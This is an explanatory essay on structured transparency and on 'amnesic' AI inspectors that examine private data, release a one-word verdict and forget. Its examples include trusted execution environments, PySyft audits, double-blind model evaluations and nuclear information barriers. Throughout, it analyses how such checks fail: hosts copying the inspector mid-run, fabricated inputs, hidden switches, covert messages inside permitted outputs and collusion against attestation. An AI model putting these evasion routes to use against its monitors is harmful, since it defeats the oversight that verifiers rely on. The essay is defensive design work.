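# Structured transparency and inspector agents that report a verdict and then forget

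## The problem of checking a closed community without exposing it

Structured transparency is a framework for sharing information under agreed rules about who may learn what, when, and for what purpose. Its five components cover privacy, verification and control over the rules. It usually aims to let one party learn the answer to a narrow question about another party's private data without getting the data itself. One proposed application is an amnesic inspector. This agent, normally an AI system, examines private data, releases only a verdict from a short fixed list such as pass, fail or unsure, and keeps nothing else afterwards.

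This problem is much older than computers. In *Tour Of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, Garfinkel illustrates it with a police officer who searches bags by hand and can't check one for weapons without learning what else is in it. A bomb-sniffing dog with a perfect nose would reveal only whether the bag contains explosives. Most agreements rely on inspections closer to the bag search. Inspectors of chemical plants see confidential business information, and a state that watches a rival dismantle a weapon may learn how the weapon works. Garfinkel notes that an agreement that would benefit both sides can become politically impossible if the intrusion is harmful enough.

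### A community that will not open its doors

In a hypothetical case, a self-governing community of digital minds, meaning minds that run as software on computers, has promised every mind inside it a minimum standard of treatment, called a welfare floor. Outsiders want to know whether the community keeps this promise, but it refuses general surveillance. Although no such community exists, the case is useful because the reasons for looking inside and the reasons for keeping people out are both unusually strong.

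*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that someone could create, imprison, copy or severely mistreat digital minds entirely within a computer, with no sign visible from outside. It concludes that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house such minds, including privately owned machines, and suggests some counterpart to the services that protect children from abuse. Asking the residents would not be enough, because they might sincerely report being content while living below an acceptable standard. The paper warns that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard even for AIs as capable as human adults, since a creator can engineer the consent.

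The reasons for refusing are just as serious. The data under inspection may include the residents themselves, as well as the papers and habits that an intrusive inspection of a human town would expose. *Secure homes for digital people*, an essay on protecting such minds with cryptography, warns that anyone who obtains a digital person's code can run any number of copies in horrible conditions, or rewind and duplicate the person without permission. Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping. A more familiar worry is that monitoring will exceed its stated scope. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* discusses AI companies that monitor users' chats for signs of harm. It points out that the same tools could be used for surveillance, and that the people being monitored have no technical means of checking that the stated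 scope is the real one.

In the example, the *inspected community* is the party whose internal life is examined, and it fears exposure. The *outside party* asks for the inspection and relies on the verdict, so it fears a false pass. The *inspector* examines the community. If the inspector is an ordinary program, it has nothing at stake, though the other parties should worry that someone will deceive or pressure it. If it is a mind, it may have something to lose when its memories are erased.

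The *host* is whoever physically controls the hardware the inspector runs on. Outsiders must worry that a community acting as host will tamper with the inspector, while the community must worry that an outside host will record everything the inspector reads. A neutral company could be the host, but both sides would have to worry about bribery and break-ins. The company would also be running a program it could not see into and would be blamed for any leak.

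To keep the example manageable, we assume that the welfare floor already exists as a rule an inspector can check, such as a requirement that every mind can pause its own work and that nobody overrides the pause. Writing such a rule is hard. Bostrom and Shulman report considerable disagreement over which systems are conscious, and they hold that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human. If the rule were badly written, the inspector's verdicts would be worthless, however well it forgot what it had seen.

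### See everything, report one word, forget

Under the proposal, the community gives the inspector access to everything relevant to the welfare floor. The inspector applies the rule, reports "pass" or "fail", and then forgets everything it saw, so the outside party learns only the verdict. Bostrom and Shulman propose something close to this for privately owned hardware: a digital mind with full access reports whether there is criminal activity and then discards its memories of the inspection. They add that its source code could be open, so that every party could verify how it works.

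*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) had already described a version for two governments that distrust each other but want a treaty on dangerous technology. The monitors would be emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. Joint teams, with members copied from each side, would monitor both territories from inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Their messages would be public and too short to hide codes, and the teams would regularly revert to saved states from before they had seen anything. A government could then admit the monitors without fearing that the other side would use what they learned to attack it, except as punishment for a violation.

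*Bits Of Secrets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, illustrates the idea with two acquaintances. One knows why the other should avoid a party but does not want to give the reason. A computer copies both minds into a sealed box, where the first copy explains and the second decides. The computer then releases a single yes or no and erases the box. The post suggests that people could also let investigators search their private stores this way to show that they hold no stolen goods. Because the first copy could threaten the second, the post proposes putting an independent judge in the box who is hard to hurt and can declare the result void. A community that badly wants to pass an inspection could likewise threaten an inspector who is alone inside it.

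A human inspector could follow every step of this procedure except the last, which is to forget. People can promise to keep quiet, but they cannot forget at will, and nobody could check a claim that they had. A former inspector can be bribed or coerced for years afterwards, and even an honest one carries the knowledge into the next job. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) notes that programmers, by contrast, can write code that neither remembers nor transmits anything beyond what the task requires, and that all the parties can inspect that code "down to the byte" before it runs.

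Both sides can also hold identical copies of a software inspector and test them in staged situations, as Shulman suggests for emulations. After the inspection, they can reset the inspector to a state saved beforehand or delete it.

This argument needs two qualifications. First, Harack's point is strongest for conventional code. A modern AI model's behaviour comes mostly from a vast collection of learned numbers, and people can inspect all of them without being able to predict what the model will do. They can read the program around the model, which determines what data go in, what comes out and what the machine stores. That may be enough to establish that the inspector forgets, but it is much weaker evidence that the inspector judges well. Second, copying also helps cheats. A dishonest host could copy the inspector halfway through its work, with everything it had seen so far, and then let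 the original erase itself on schedule. Any workable design has to prevent this, and most of the tools below exist for this or a similar purpose.

### The tools

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same hash, a file with one letter changed gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. *Hashmarks* (2023) uses this to test AI models for dangerous expertise. Experts write questions and publish only the hashes of the correct answers. A developer can hash a model's answer and see whether it matches, but can't feasibly work out the correct answer from its hash alone. If an answer is guessable, however, anyone can hash every candidate and compare. To make this harder, *Hashmarks* uses a deliberately slow hash function, and it is also common to mix in a secret random number.

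A *hash commitment* is a published hash of a private file, which lets someone who later sees the file check that it has not changed. The community could publish a hash of its records in January, and in June the inspector could confirm that it had received those same records. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar scheme for data centres. The verifier receives only signed hashes, while the party being verified keeps the readable evidence and may later have to submit a random part of it for examination. A hash commitment proves that nobody has altered the records since January, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

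To create a *digital signature*, the owner of a private key uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this owner signed exactly this message. If the inspector signs its verdict, a host cannot change "fail" to "pass" on the way out, provided that the private key stays private, which is a reason to keep it somewhere the host cannot reach.

A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is meant to be such a place. It is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists versions from Intel, AMD and ARM, and explains that the isolation holds even against the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*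 (2024) describes a TEE as a program with a single opening for inputs and outputs, which holds temporary values in memory while it computes. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the chip encrypts that memory with a key that it creates when the environment starts and destroys when it stops, so anything left in memory should be unreadable. The isolation does not stop a program inside the environment from sending data out, and *Double Blind Evals* warns that untrusted software could do this.

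The community can use *remote attestation* to check which program is inside. As the program loads, the chip computes a hash of its code and settings, known as a measurement. The community sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip replies with a signed report containing the measurement and the number, which shows that the report is new. The signature traces back to a key that the chip's manufacturer certified. The community then compares the measurement with the hash of the program it has already read, and releases its data only if the two match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the wider practice, confidential computing, as one in which several parties hand over encrypted data that only one particular program can open, after they have all had the chance to study its code.

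The UK AI Security Institute has already used this technology in a pilot of confidential AI evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, but it is not yet routine. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a way for customers to run its models under such protection.

*Auditor in a box* explains that attestation converts a promise about how someone will handle data into a checkable statement about which code ran. But Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that a user who did not write the attested code still has to work out whether it guarantees privacy or guarantees that the service will keep everything. The same guide adds that anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports about programs that never ran. Harack thinks confidential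 computing is probably good enough for AI work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, but would not assume that it can protect extremely sensitive data, such as state secrets or the formula for Coca-Cola, and would not rely on it against a determined great power. A community whose residents could be stolen as files might reasonably consider its data extremely sensitive.

The last distinction is between the *weights* and the *context* of the AI model inside the box. The weights are numbers set by training, and the context is the material the model is reading for the current task. The software uses both to produce an answer, and in ordinary use this doesn't change the weights. Once the software clears the context, the next run can start from the same weights with no trace of the last one. Engineers call a system stateless if it carries nothing over from one run to the next.

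Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports a concern that pieces of people's information remain in models trained on it. It describes the ideal remedy as recovering the exact model that would have resulted without the deleted data. An inspector agent that is meant to forget should therefore read the community's records as context and never train on them, an option that human inspectors don't have.

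### Two questions of trust

The inspected community needs assurance that the inspector will forget what it saw, while the outside party needs assurance that the verdict is true. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the secure evaluation environment must provide both. The verifier relies on it to produce an accurate disclosure in an agreed format, and the party under inspection relies on it to reveal nothing else.

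An inspection can protect a community's privacy without informing outsiders, or inform them without protecting its privacy. A program that prints "pass" without looking at anything would expose nothing about the community, but it would also give outsiders no information. Outsiders would be satisfied by a scrupulous inspector that published its notes, but the community would never let it in.

Even an honest inspector running on sound hardware can be wrong, because it judges only what it receives. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which considers automated inspectors for AI law, warns that an inspector without all the relevant facts may label a non-compliant system compliant. Checks of the welfare floor are especially vulnerable to this error. A pass means that no mind anywhere in the community lives below the floor, and Garfinkel cautions that it is much harder to prove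 that something is absent from a whole territory than to prove that it is present. A community with something to hide could keep a few computers off the list without having to corrupt the inspector.

The two demands also conflict. Outsiders who doubt a verdict would ordinarily want to see the inspector's evidence or question the inspector again, but the community agreed to the inspection on the condition that outsiders could do neither.

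## The five parts of structured transparency

Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel, Eric Drexler and several colleagues proposed structured transparency in 2020 as a general way to describe conflicts like this one, and revised the framework in 2024. It treats privacy as a matter of information flows, or movements of information from one party to another, each with its own rules. In the running example, the parties might agree to let one named body learn once a year whether every mind can pause its own work, and use the answer only to decide whether to keep trading with the community.

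### What goes wrong when people share information

Someone who receives a copy of information gains control over it, and usually no technical barrier stops them from sharing it or using it for something else. This is the *copy problem*. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of DukeMTMC, a public image dataset that its owners withdrew after a controversy over the use of ordinary people's faces without permission. Copies stayed freely available online, and academic papers kept using them. The problem is worse in the community of digital minds, because a copied file may be a person.

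The *bundling problem* is that the fact someone wants to share often comes attached to facts they would rather keep private. A customer who shows a driver's licence to enter a bar also reveals her height and eye colour. She can't show only her date of birth, because the barman needs the rest of the card to check that it is hers. A log that shows whether minds can pause their work would probably also show what they were working on.

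The *edit problem* is that whoever stores a piece of information can change it before sending it, and the recipient can't tell.

One remedy for these problems is a trusted third party who checks everything and passes on only what the recipient needs. But that party then knows more than anyone else and could misuse the information, so someone has to watch it too. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) call this the *recursive oversight problem* in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. The amnesic inspector is meant to provide the same oversight and then forget what it saw, so that no such party remains.

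The 2020 version of the framework listed only the problems of copying, bundling and recursive oversight. The 2023 paper and the 2024 revision also include the edit problem, and the revision treats copying as the root problem, which the other three make worse. Including the edit problem matters for inspections because editing mainly threatens the outside party, while the other problems mainly threaten the party that discloses. According to the revision, the copy problem has no solution. If so, the safest course is to give outsiders only answers computed from the data.

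### The five components

Bluemke and colleagues compare the components of structured transparency to precautions for sending a letter. The envelope provides input privacy, because the people who carry the letter can't read it. The writer provides output privacy by leaving out sensitive personal details. A signature provides input verification, and a wax seal provides output verification by showing that nobody tampered with the letter. Sending the letter in a safe that only the intended recipient can open provides flow governance. The analogy is loosest for output verification, because the postal service only has to deliver a letter unchanged, whereas an inspector has to turn many records into a judgement.

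*Input privacy* is the ability to process information without gaining interpretable access to it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted, and secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Bluemke and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while multi-party computation needs less computation but many more messages. A TEE can do a similar job in hardware. *Double Blind Evals* gives the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They both check which program the TEE has loaded, then send in their balances. The program reports who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down.

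In the running example, input privacy means that the host can run the inspector but can't read what the inspector reads. Without it, the host could keep a full copy of the community even if the inspector forgot everything. Because the inspector reads everything, input privacy here applies to the people and companies around the inspector, and it holds only if nothing readable is left in the box afterwards.

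*Output privacy* means that the person who receives a result can't use it to infer anything further about the input. Perfect input privacy doesn't guarantee this. The poorer millionaire learns that the other has more than she does, and if she could repeat the comparison with invented balances, she could close in on the other's exact balance. An outside party could do much the same to the community by asking for a verdict on one building, then asking again with one computer left out. If the verdicts differ, the outside party learns something about whoever runs on that computer.

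The main tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to a result so that it would look almost the same if any one person's data were missing. This strictly limits how much anyone can learn from that person's data. Differential privacy suits averages over large groups, but it's an awkward fit for a welfare floor. One mistreated mind is enough to fail the community, and noise that hides any single mind's records would also hide that failure. An inspector that reports pass or fail will probably have to protect residents mainly by limiting what outsiders may ask and how often.

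*Input verification* lets a recipient check that information comes from a trusted source or has some other attribute, such as a date within a certain range. The usual tools are digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The customer at the bar could use such tools to prove that she is over the legal drinking age without showing her name, address or date of birth. The community's computers could sign each log entry as they write it, and the inspector could check the signatures. Without input verification, the community could give the inspector invented records of a contented population, and the inspector would honestly report a pass.

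*Output verification* lets someone check properties of the computation that produced a result. For example, remote attestation shows which program a TEE has loaded, and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computer carried out a calculation correctly. Without output verification, a host could run genuine records through some other program and present its meaningless verdict as the inspector's.

*Flow governance* means that everyone with a legitimate concern about how information is used has a guarantee that it will flow only as intended. In practice, this depends on who has the authority to change the flow. A traditional safe-deposit box can require several keys to open, and secure multi-party computation can impose a similar rule on data, so that nobody can use the data unless several parties agree.

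Suppose the agreed question is whether every mind can pause its own work, and someone with sole control of the program changes it to whether any mind is planning to leave. The records are still genuine, the host still sees none of them, and the program still runs exactly as written and answers in one word. The other four components all work, but the welfare inspection has become political surveillance. If the community had sole control, it could instead lower the minimum standard until it was sure to pass.

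### Checking without looking

Bluemke and colleagues don't think every situation needs all five components, and they warn that the components can conflict. For example, input and output privacy together can leave recipients unable to tell whether the information they receive is accurate, because people have traditionally verified things by looking at them, as a tax auditor reads the accounts to rule out fraud.

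Computing on hidden data is supposed to ease this conflict by moving the check inside the private computation. The community's computers would sign and encrypt their records and send them to a TEE, where the inspector would check the signatures, apply the rule, and sign a verdict. Outsiders would receive the verdict with a hardware report of the program that produced it. They could then have some confidence in the records and the computation without seeing the records. Bluemke and colleagues think this can overcome the recursive oversight problem, because an auditor could run targeted tests, such as a search for signs of fraud, and learn only the results.

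*Double Blind Evals* says users of a TEE still have to trust that the company running the computer and the company that made the chip won't collude against them.

One party's privacy can also trade off against another's, as Hall and colleagues found with Syft, a software platform for this kind of work. In their experiment, one party wanted to classify private images with someone else's neural network. Calculating with encrypted images is slow, so the image owner ran the first part of the network unencrypted on their own computer and encrypted only the intermediate results before sending them on. Handing over more of the network cut the computing time from 4.17 seconds to 97 milliseconds and roughly halved the size of the messages. But it also revealed more of the network to the image owner, who could have stolen it if given too much. The design was weaker on verification, because the image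 owner had to judge the network's quality by the credibility of an authority that had vouched for its owner.

### Appropriate flows, and who decides

The idea that privacy is about flows comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Her theory of *contextual integrity* holds that people mainly want information to flow appropriately, and that restricting access is only part of this. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. For example, patients expect their doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but would object if the doctor discussed it with their employer. Hall and colleagues describe structured transparency as an extension of this theory. Nissenbaum's theory describes the parties and the norms that bind them, and structured transparency adds the five properties that engineers can try to build.

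Contextual integrity also distinguishes the sender of information from its subject, who may be someone else. In the running example, the sender is presumably whoever governs the community, and the subjects are its residents. A government that mistreats some of its residents has a motive to refuse an inspection on privacy grounds, while the residents might want one. The definition of flow governance seems to give residents a say, since it covers each party with a concern or standing, but it doesn't specify who decides which parties have standing.

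Under Nissenbaum's theory, when a new system breaks established norms, people should ask whether the change serves the purposes and values of the setting. The tools of structured transparency include no such test. The framework's designers describe them as morally agnostic and say that anyone who calls a flow ideal must also ask "ideal for whom?" In their example, a malevolent company trains an algorithm on its users' online activity while the data stay encrypted, then applies differential privacy to the results. This achieves both input and output privacy, but the company can still use what it learned to manipulate those users.

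### Drexler's building blocks

Eric Drexler, who suggested the name "structured transparency", approaches it as a security question. His essay *Security without Dystopia* disputes the common view that societies must choose between invasive surveillance and vulnerability, and offers a set of controls that designers can combine.

*Rate control* limits how many questions anyone can ask. Drexler calls the limit a query budget and argues that it can block mass surveillance by forcing investigators to save their questions for what matters. *Query filtering* limits which questions the system will answer, perhaps with an exception for formal criminal investigations under strict oversight. With both in place, the outside party could ask the inspector only about the welfare floor, and only a few times a year.

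*Time windows* limit what period a question can cover or when an answer becomes available. A system might open recent data to people dealing with an active threat while keeping older records sealed, or it might hold back tactically sensitive information until later. The community could limit the inspector to the past year's logs, or delay a verdict for a month so that outsiders could not connect it with a particular day's events. *Redaction* removes identifying details. A more advanced version could show that somebody had done something but withhold the name until the right people gave permission.

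*Revocable permissions* let overseers cut off access after an abuse or allow a deeper investigation after a discovery. Drexler suggests requiring keys from several parties for sensitive steps.

In *pattern discovery*, an AI system inside a secure environment reads everything and reports only specific findings, without exposing all the clues that led to them. This is close to the amnesic inspector, but Drexler's AI can pass evidence to people for further evaluation, and the essay doesn't discuss making the AI forget.

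Drexler combines these controls in a sketch of a system for detecting domestic threats such as bombings or bioterrorism. AI systems search rich sources of data but can report only specific threats. Human investigators may then ask a limited number of questions about a particular case. Substantial evidence of a serious threat allows them to ask more, much as it might lead a court to issue a subpoena. A welfare inspection could work similarly. Outsiders would learn from a bare "fail" that some mind was suffering, but not which one or how to help, so the parties might agree in advance that a fail allows a fuller inspection.

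Most of these controls protect the party under inspection. Rate control, redaction and time windows mainly serve output privacy, while query filtering and revocable permissions are forms of flow governance. None of them shows that the records are genuine or that the inspector ran correctly. Drexler lists trust among the unsolved challenges and suggests that openness about a system's design and operation could help rivals accept it.

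### Outside code on Dailymotion's data

In 2019, after a terrorist attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, governments and technology companies formed the Christchurch Call to fight extremist content online. They wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms steer people towards such material, but companies were reluctant to show outsiders their users' data or trade secrets. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* lists some older workarounds, such as making researchers travel to a secure facility or giving them temporary access and then deleting all the data and code.

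In 2023 OpenMined tested another approach with its PySyft software at several companies, including the French video platform Dailymotion. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the steps. Dailymotion loaded a private dataset onto a secure server. The dataset recorded each video's title, its tags and how strongly the company's algorithm had recommended it. The company also gave researchers mock data with the same structure as the real data, so they could write and test their code. The researchers then proposed to study whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation of what it would do. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data, and the researchers received the results.

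They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. OpenMined reports that they also found that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, a less even spread than researchers found in a similar study of LinkedIn.

The project provided input privacy, because the researchers analysed data they never saw. It's less clear how much formal output privacy it provided at Dailymotion. According to a UK government case study, *OpenMined*, differential privacy covered every result at both LinkedIn and Dailymotion, and the software enforced a privacy budget that the data owner set. OpenDP, the project that supplied the differential privacy software, describes that requirement only for LinkedIn, whose dataset had about 70 million rows. Either way, Dailymotion could have refused to run code that would reveal too much.

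Flow governance existed too, but it was one-sided, since the company could veto any question. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would prefer to decline. Verification was mostly missing. Dailymotion supplied the data and ran the server, and in the set-up Beers and Toner describe, the researchers had no independent way to check that the data were complete or that their code had run unaltered. They say future versions could add protection against owners who delete records before an audit. The lack of verification may not matter much with a cooperative company, but a community suspected of mistreating its residents would also be supplying the data and running the server.

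### A test that neither side could see in full

The 2024 pilot by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic addressed part of this weakness by moving the computation to a TEE. It imitated a situation in which a government has secret questions about biology and a company has a secret AI model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used public stand-ins for both: GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows from a public biology dataset.

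Each organisation put its asset on its own server, along with a fabricated version for others to inspect. A researcher used the fabricated versions to write the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules about what could go in, what could come out, and how the program could run. Staff at both organisations reviewed the code and the rules. They could also use remote attestation to check the software on the TEE, a machine in Microsoft's cloud with a protected processor and graphics chip. Once both had signed off, the model and the questions travelled to the TEE over encrypted channels, the code ran, and the result went to the researcher. The TEE then shut down and removed what was left inside. Both organisations had approved the software that did this, which makes the system a small working example of a program that reports and forgets.

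The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what to run.

Unlike the Dailymotion project, the pilot gave input privacy to both sides. It also provided output verification, through certificates that the TEE had run only the approved code. Flow governance was more balanced, since either party could refuse. The parties handled output privacy through their rules about what could leave and who could receive it. Input verification was still weak. Beers and Toner say later versions should prevent an audited model from being swapped for an unaudited one, and the attested software would have tested a substitute in the same way. The pilot also exposed some things that a real company would want to hide. Trask and colleagues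 note that the researcher could see the model's full architecture, and Beers and Toner add that Anthropic could read the evaluation code.

Using public files also meant that nobody had to trust the system with a real secret. That changed in August 2026, when Isaac, Messing and Lum announced tests of a proprietary Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, against confidential questions in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this as the milestone that the 2024 pilot had not reached. One set of questions came from Singapore's AI safety institute. The other came from the AILuminate benchmark's reserve of questions that no model had ever processed, and the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran that test.

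When real secrets were involved, unlike in the pilot, each side wanted to hide some of its code as well as its data, but nobody can approve code they aren't allowed to read. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that each party black out the sensitive passages of its code, while software confirms that those passages use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. A community could use the same approach to check an inspector whose designers wanted to keep its detection methods secret.

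Google DeepMind's model depended on too much proprietary code for this to work, and rewriting that code would have been too large a job. AVERI therefore accepted that the test would run some code it could not inspect. Google also owned the cloud the test ran on, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. *Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that this increases the trust users must place in Google. In the running example, this would be like the community owning the inspector's computer and also issuing the certificate that the computer was sound.

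In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to work with OpenMined on private methods for evaluating AI (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). *Double Blind Evals* reports that the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and on reading each other's code. Hardware speed is no longer the main obstacle, it reports, because the protection adds less than 5% to the computation.

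## Verdict-only inspection in nuclear arms control

Long before anyone tested a secret AI model inside a TEE, weapons laboratories were trying to build a machine that could examine a secret object and report only a one-word verdict. Past arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow focused on missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that this was partly because delivery vehicles seemed a fair proxy for nuclear strength, and partly because it was hard to check warheads without revealing their design. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need such a check, because a country could otherwise hand over convincing fakes and keep its weapons.

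The inspector therefore has to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. Design details could help other countries build weapons, or help a rival work out how well the owner's weapons perform. Mayhew (2021) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire such weapons, even indirectly, so even a government with nothing to hide could not open the container for international inspectors. Every inspection device built so far is a prototype, and according to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's warheads under an arms control agreement.

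### The information barrier

The plutonium and uranium in a warhead give off gamma rays and neutrons. A detector can sort the gamma rays by energy into a spectrum, which depends on the isotopes in the warhead, their mass and their arrangement. The spectrum is good evidence that a warhead is real, but it also reveals part of the design.

An *information barrier* is a measuring system that takes in the whole spectrum but displays only a pass or a fail. The host puts the warhead, usually in a closed container, in front of the detector. A sealed computer compares the spectrum with a standard that both sides agreed on beforehand. A green light means the object meets the standard, and a red light means it doesn't. The system then discards the measurement. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) lists a project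 that Brookhaven National Laboratory began in the late 1980s as one of the earliest such systems.

In the *attribute* approach, the standard is a set of thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser, Barak and Goldston write in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the weakness of this approach is that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which fakes will pass. A community that knew every detail of its welfare floor would have the same advantage. In the *template* approach, the computer compares the object with a warhead that both sides already accept as real, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from deployed missiles. A template is harder to fool, but it is secret, so the machine has to store it safely between inspections while forgetting all other secrets.

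### Two parties, one machine

*Certification* is how the host satisfies itself that the equipment won't reveal secrets, and *authentication* is how the inspector satisfies itself that the result is genuine. In the community of digital minds, the residents' government would want to certify the inspector agent, and the outside party would want to authenticate it.

A device can leak information through more than its lights. For example, Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, notes that a measurement that finishes quickly suggests a strong radioactive source. Hosts also have to check for radio signals and sounds, and designers of other treaty sensors worried about messages hidden inside permitted ones. Inspectors mainly fear a *hidden switch*, which makes the device work correctly during tests but lets the host alter the results in real use. Tolk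 warns that performance testing will not detect one.

Whoever supplies the device has the best chance to tamper with it. A host that builds the device and controls the room can make it show a pass whenever it wants, as Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) explains, while an inspector who builds it could hide a recorder inside. Buying a standard product from a shop doesn't remove the risk. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, argues that the supplier is in effect the last party to have had sole control of the device. If the host buys it and keeps it in a cupboard until the inspectors arrive, the inspectors should treat it as supplied by the host.

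The two kinds of checking also interfere with each other. Mayhew describes what would have happened if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had supplied equipment to inspect American or Russian plutonium. The host country would have examined it by methods it did not disclose. If it rejected the equipment, it might not have explained why or given it back. If it accepted the equipment, the IAEA would have had to check that nobody had altered it during the examination.

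*Random selection* reduces the supplier's advantage. One side supplies many identical devices, and the other chooses some to take apart and some to use. The supplier doesn't know which devices will be used, so it can't rig only those. Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspectors supply *n* copies and the host destroys all but two in checking them. They put the chance that tampering escapes notice at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. That is the chance that the last two copies are both rigged if the inspectors rigged exactly two. If a single rigged copy is enough to steal the secret, it survives with probability 2/*n*, or one in five for ten copies.

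Tolk adds that inspectors can use random selection at any stage until the device has measured a secret object, but not afterward. Similar questions of custody apply to an AI inspector, since somebody has to look after its hardware before and after the inspection.

### What governments built

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, an effort to put surplus weapons plutonium under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in classified form. Their experts reduced the inspection to three questions: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. The answers to the first two would come from a gamma-ray spectrum, and the mass would come from a neutron count.

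The initiative ended before anyone used the method, but the technical work went on. VNIIEF, a Russian weapons institute, built the device with American money and demonstrated it in 2009 (Smith and Macarthur, *AVNG*, 2019). It was closer to a room than a box, and it relied more on software to protect secrets than earlier American systems had. If anyone opened it while it was in secure mode, it shut down. Mayhew reports that the demonstrations satisfied Russian security officials. However, the IAEA would still have had to authenticate the device before using it, so the project made more progress on assuring the host that its secrets were safe than on assuring inspectors that they could trust the result.

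Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They designed the equipment jointly and first tested two prototypes in June 2009, during an exercise at a mock dismantlement site in Norway (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). The early version detected radioactive cobalt, used as a stand-in for weapons material. A later version measured plutonium and checked whether the ratio of two isotopes was above a threshold.

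Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the team tested this version at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams. They then improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. The team used the results to study how often the device would wrongly pass or fail an object in the laboratory, but the paper gives no figures. It calls the device a research tool and says several factors would make it hard to use in the field.

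The project also showed how much an inspector needs to know besides the verdict. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played the inspectors at a British weapons site. For security reasons, their hosts would not give them plans of the building or discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors could not judge whether the seals would work or whether their hosts could fool the detector, and they left unsure how the operations they had discussed fitted into the dismantlement process. An outside party that knew nothing about the layout of the community's computers would have similar trouble interpreting a passing verdict.

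### Simpler machines

Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a viable information barrier that satisfied both sides. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics and proposed using much older electronics.

Their device runs on an Apple IIe with a 6502 processor, a chip from the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, and hobbyists have mapped its whole circuit. It is also implausible that anyone built in a weakness to defeat warhead inspections, because the chip was designed forty years before the inspection system existed.

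Kütt and Glaser tested the device with small radioactive sources. A cobalt source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium nearby stood in for the fake. In each run the computer recorded 262,144 gamma rays and sorted them into twelve energy bands. It then added up (*M* − *T*)²/*T* across the bands, where *M* is the measured count in a band and *T* is the template's count. A large total means a poor match, and the researchers set the limit, arbitrarily, at 100. They ran the test 150 times on each object, and the two groups of scores were clearly distinct. This is encouraging, but 150 runs without a mistake can't rule out an error rate of 1% or 2%, and a warhead is much more complicated than a cobalt source.

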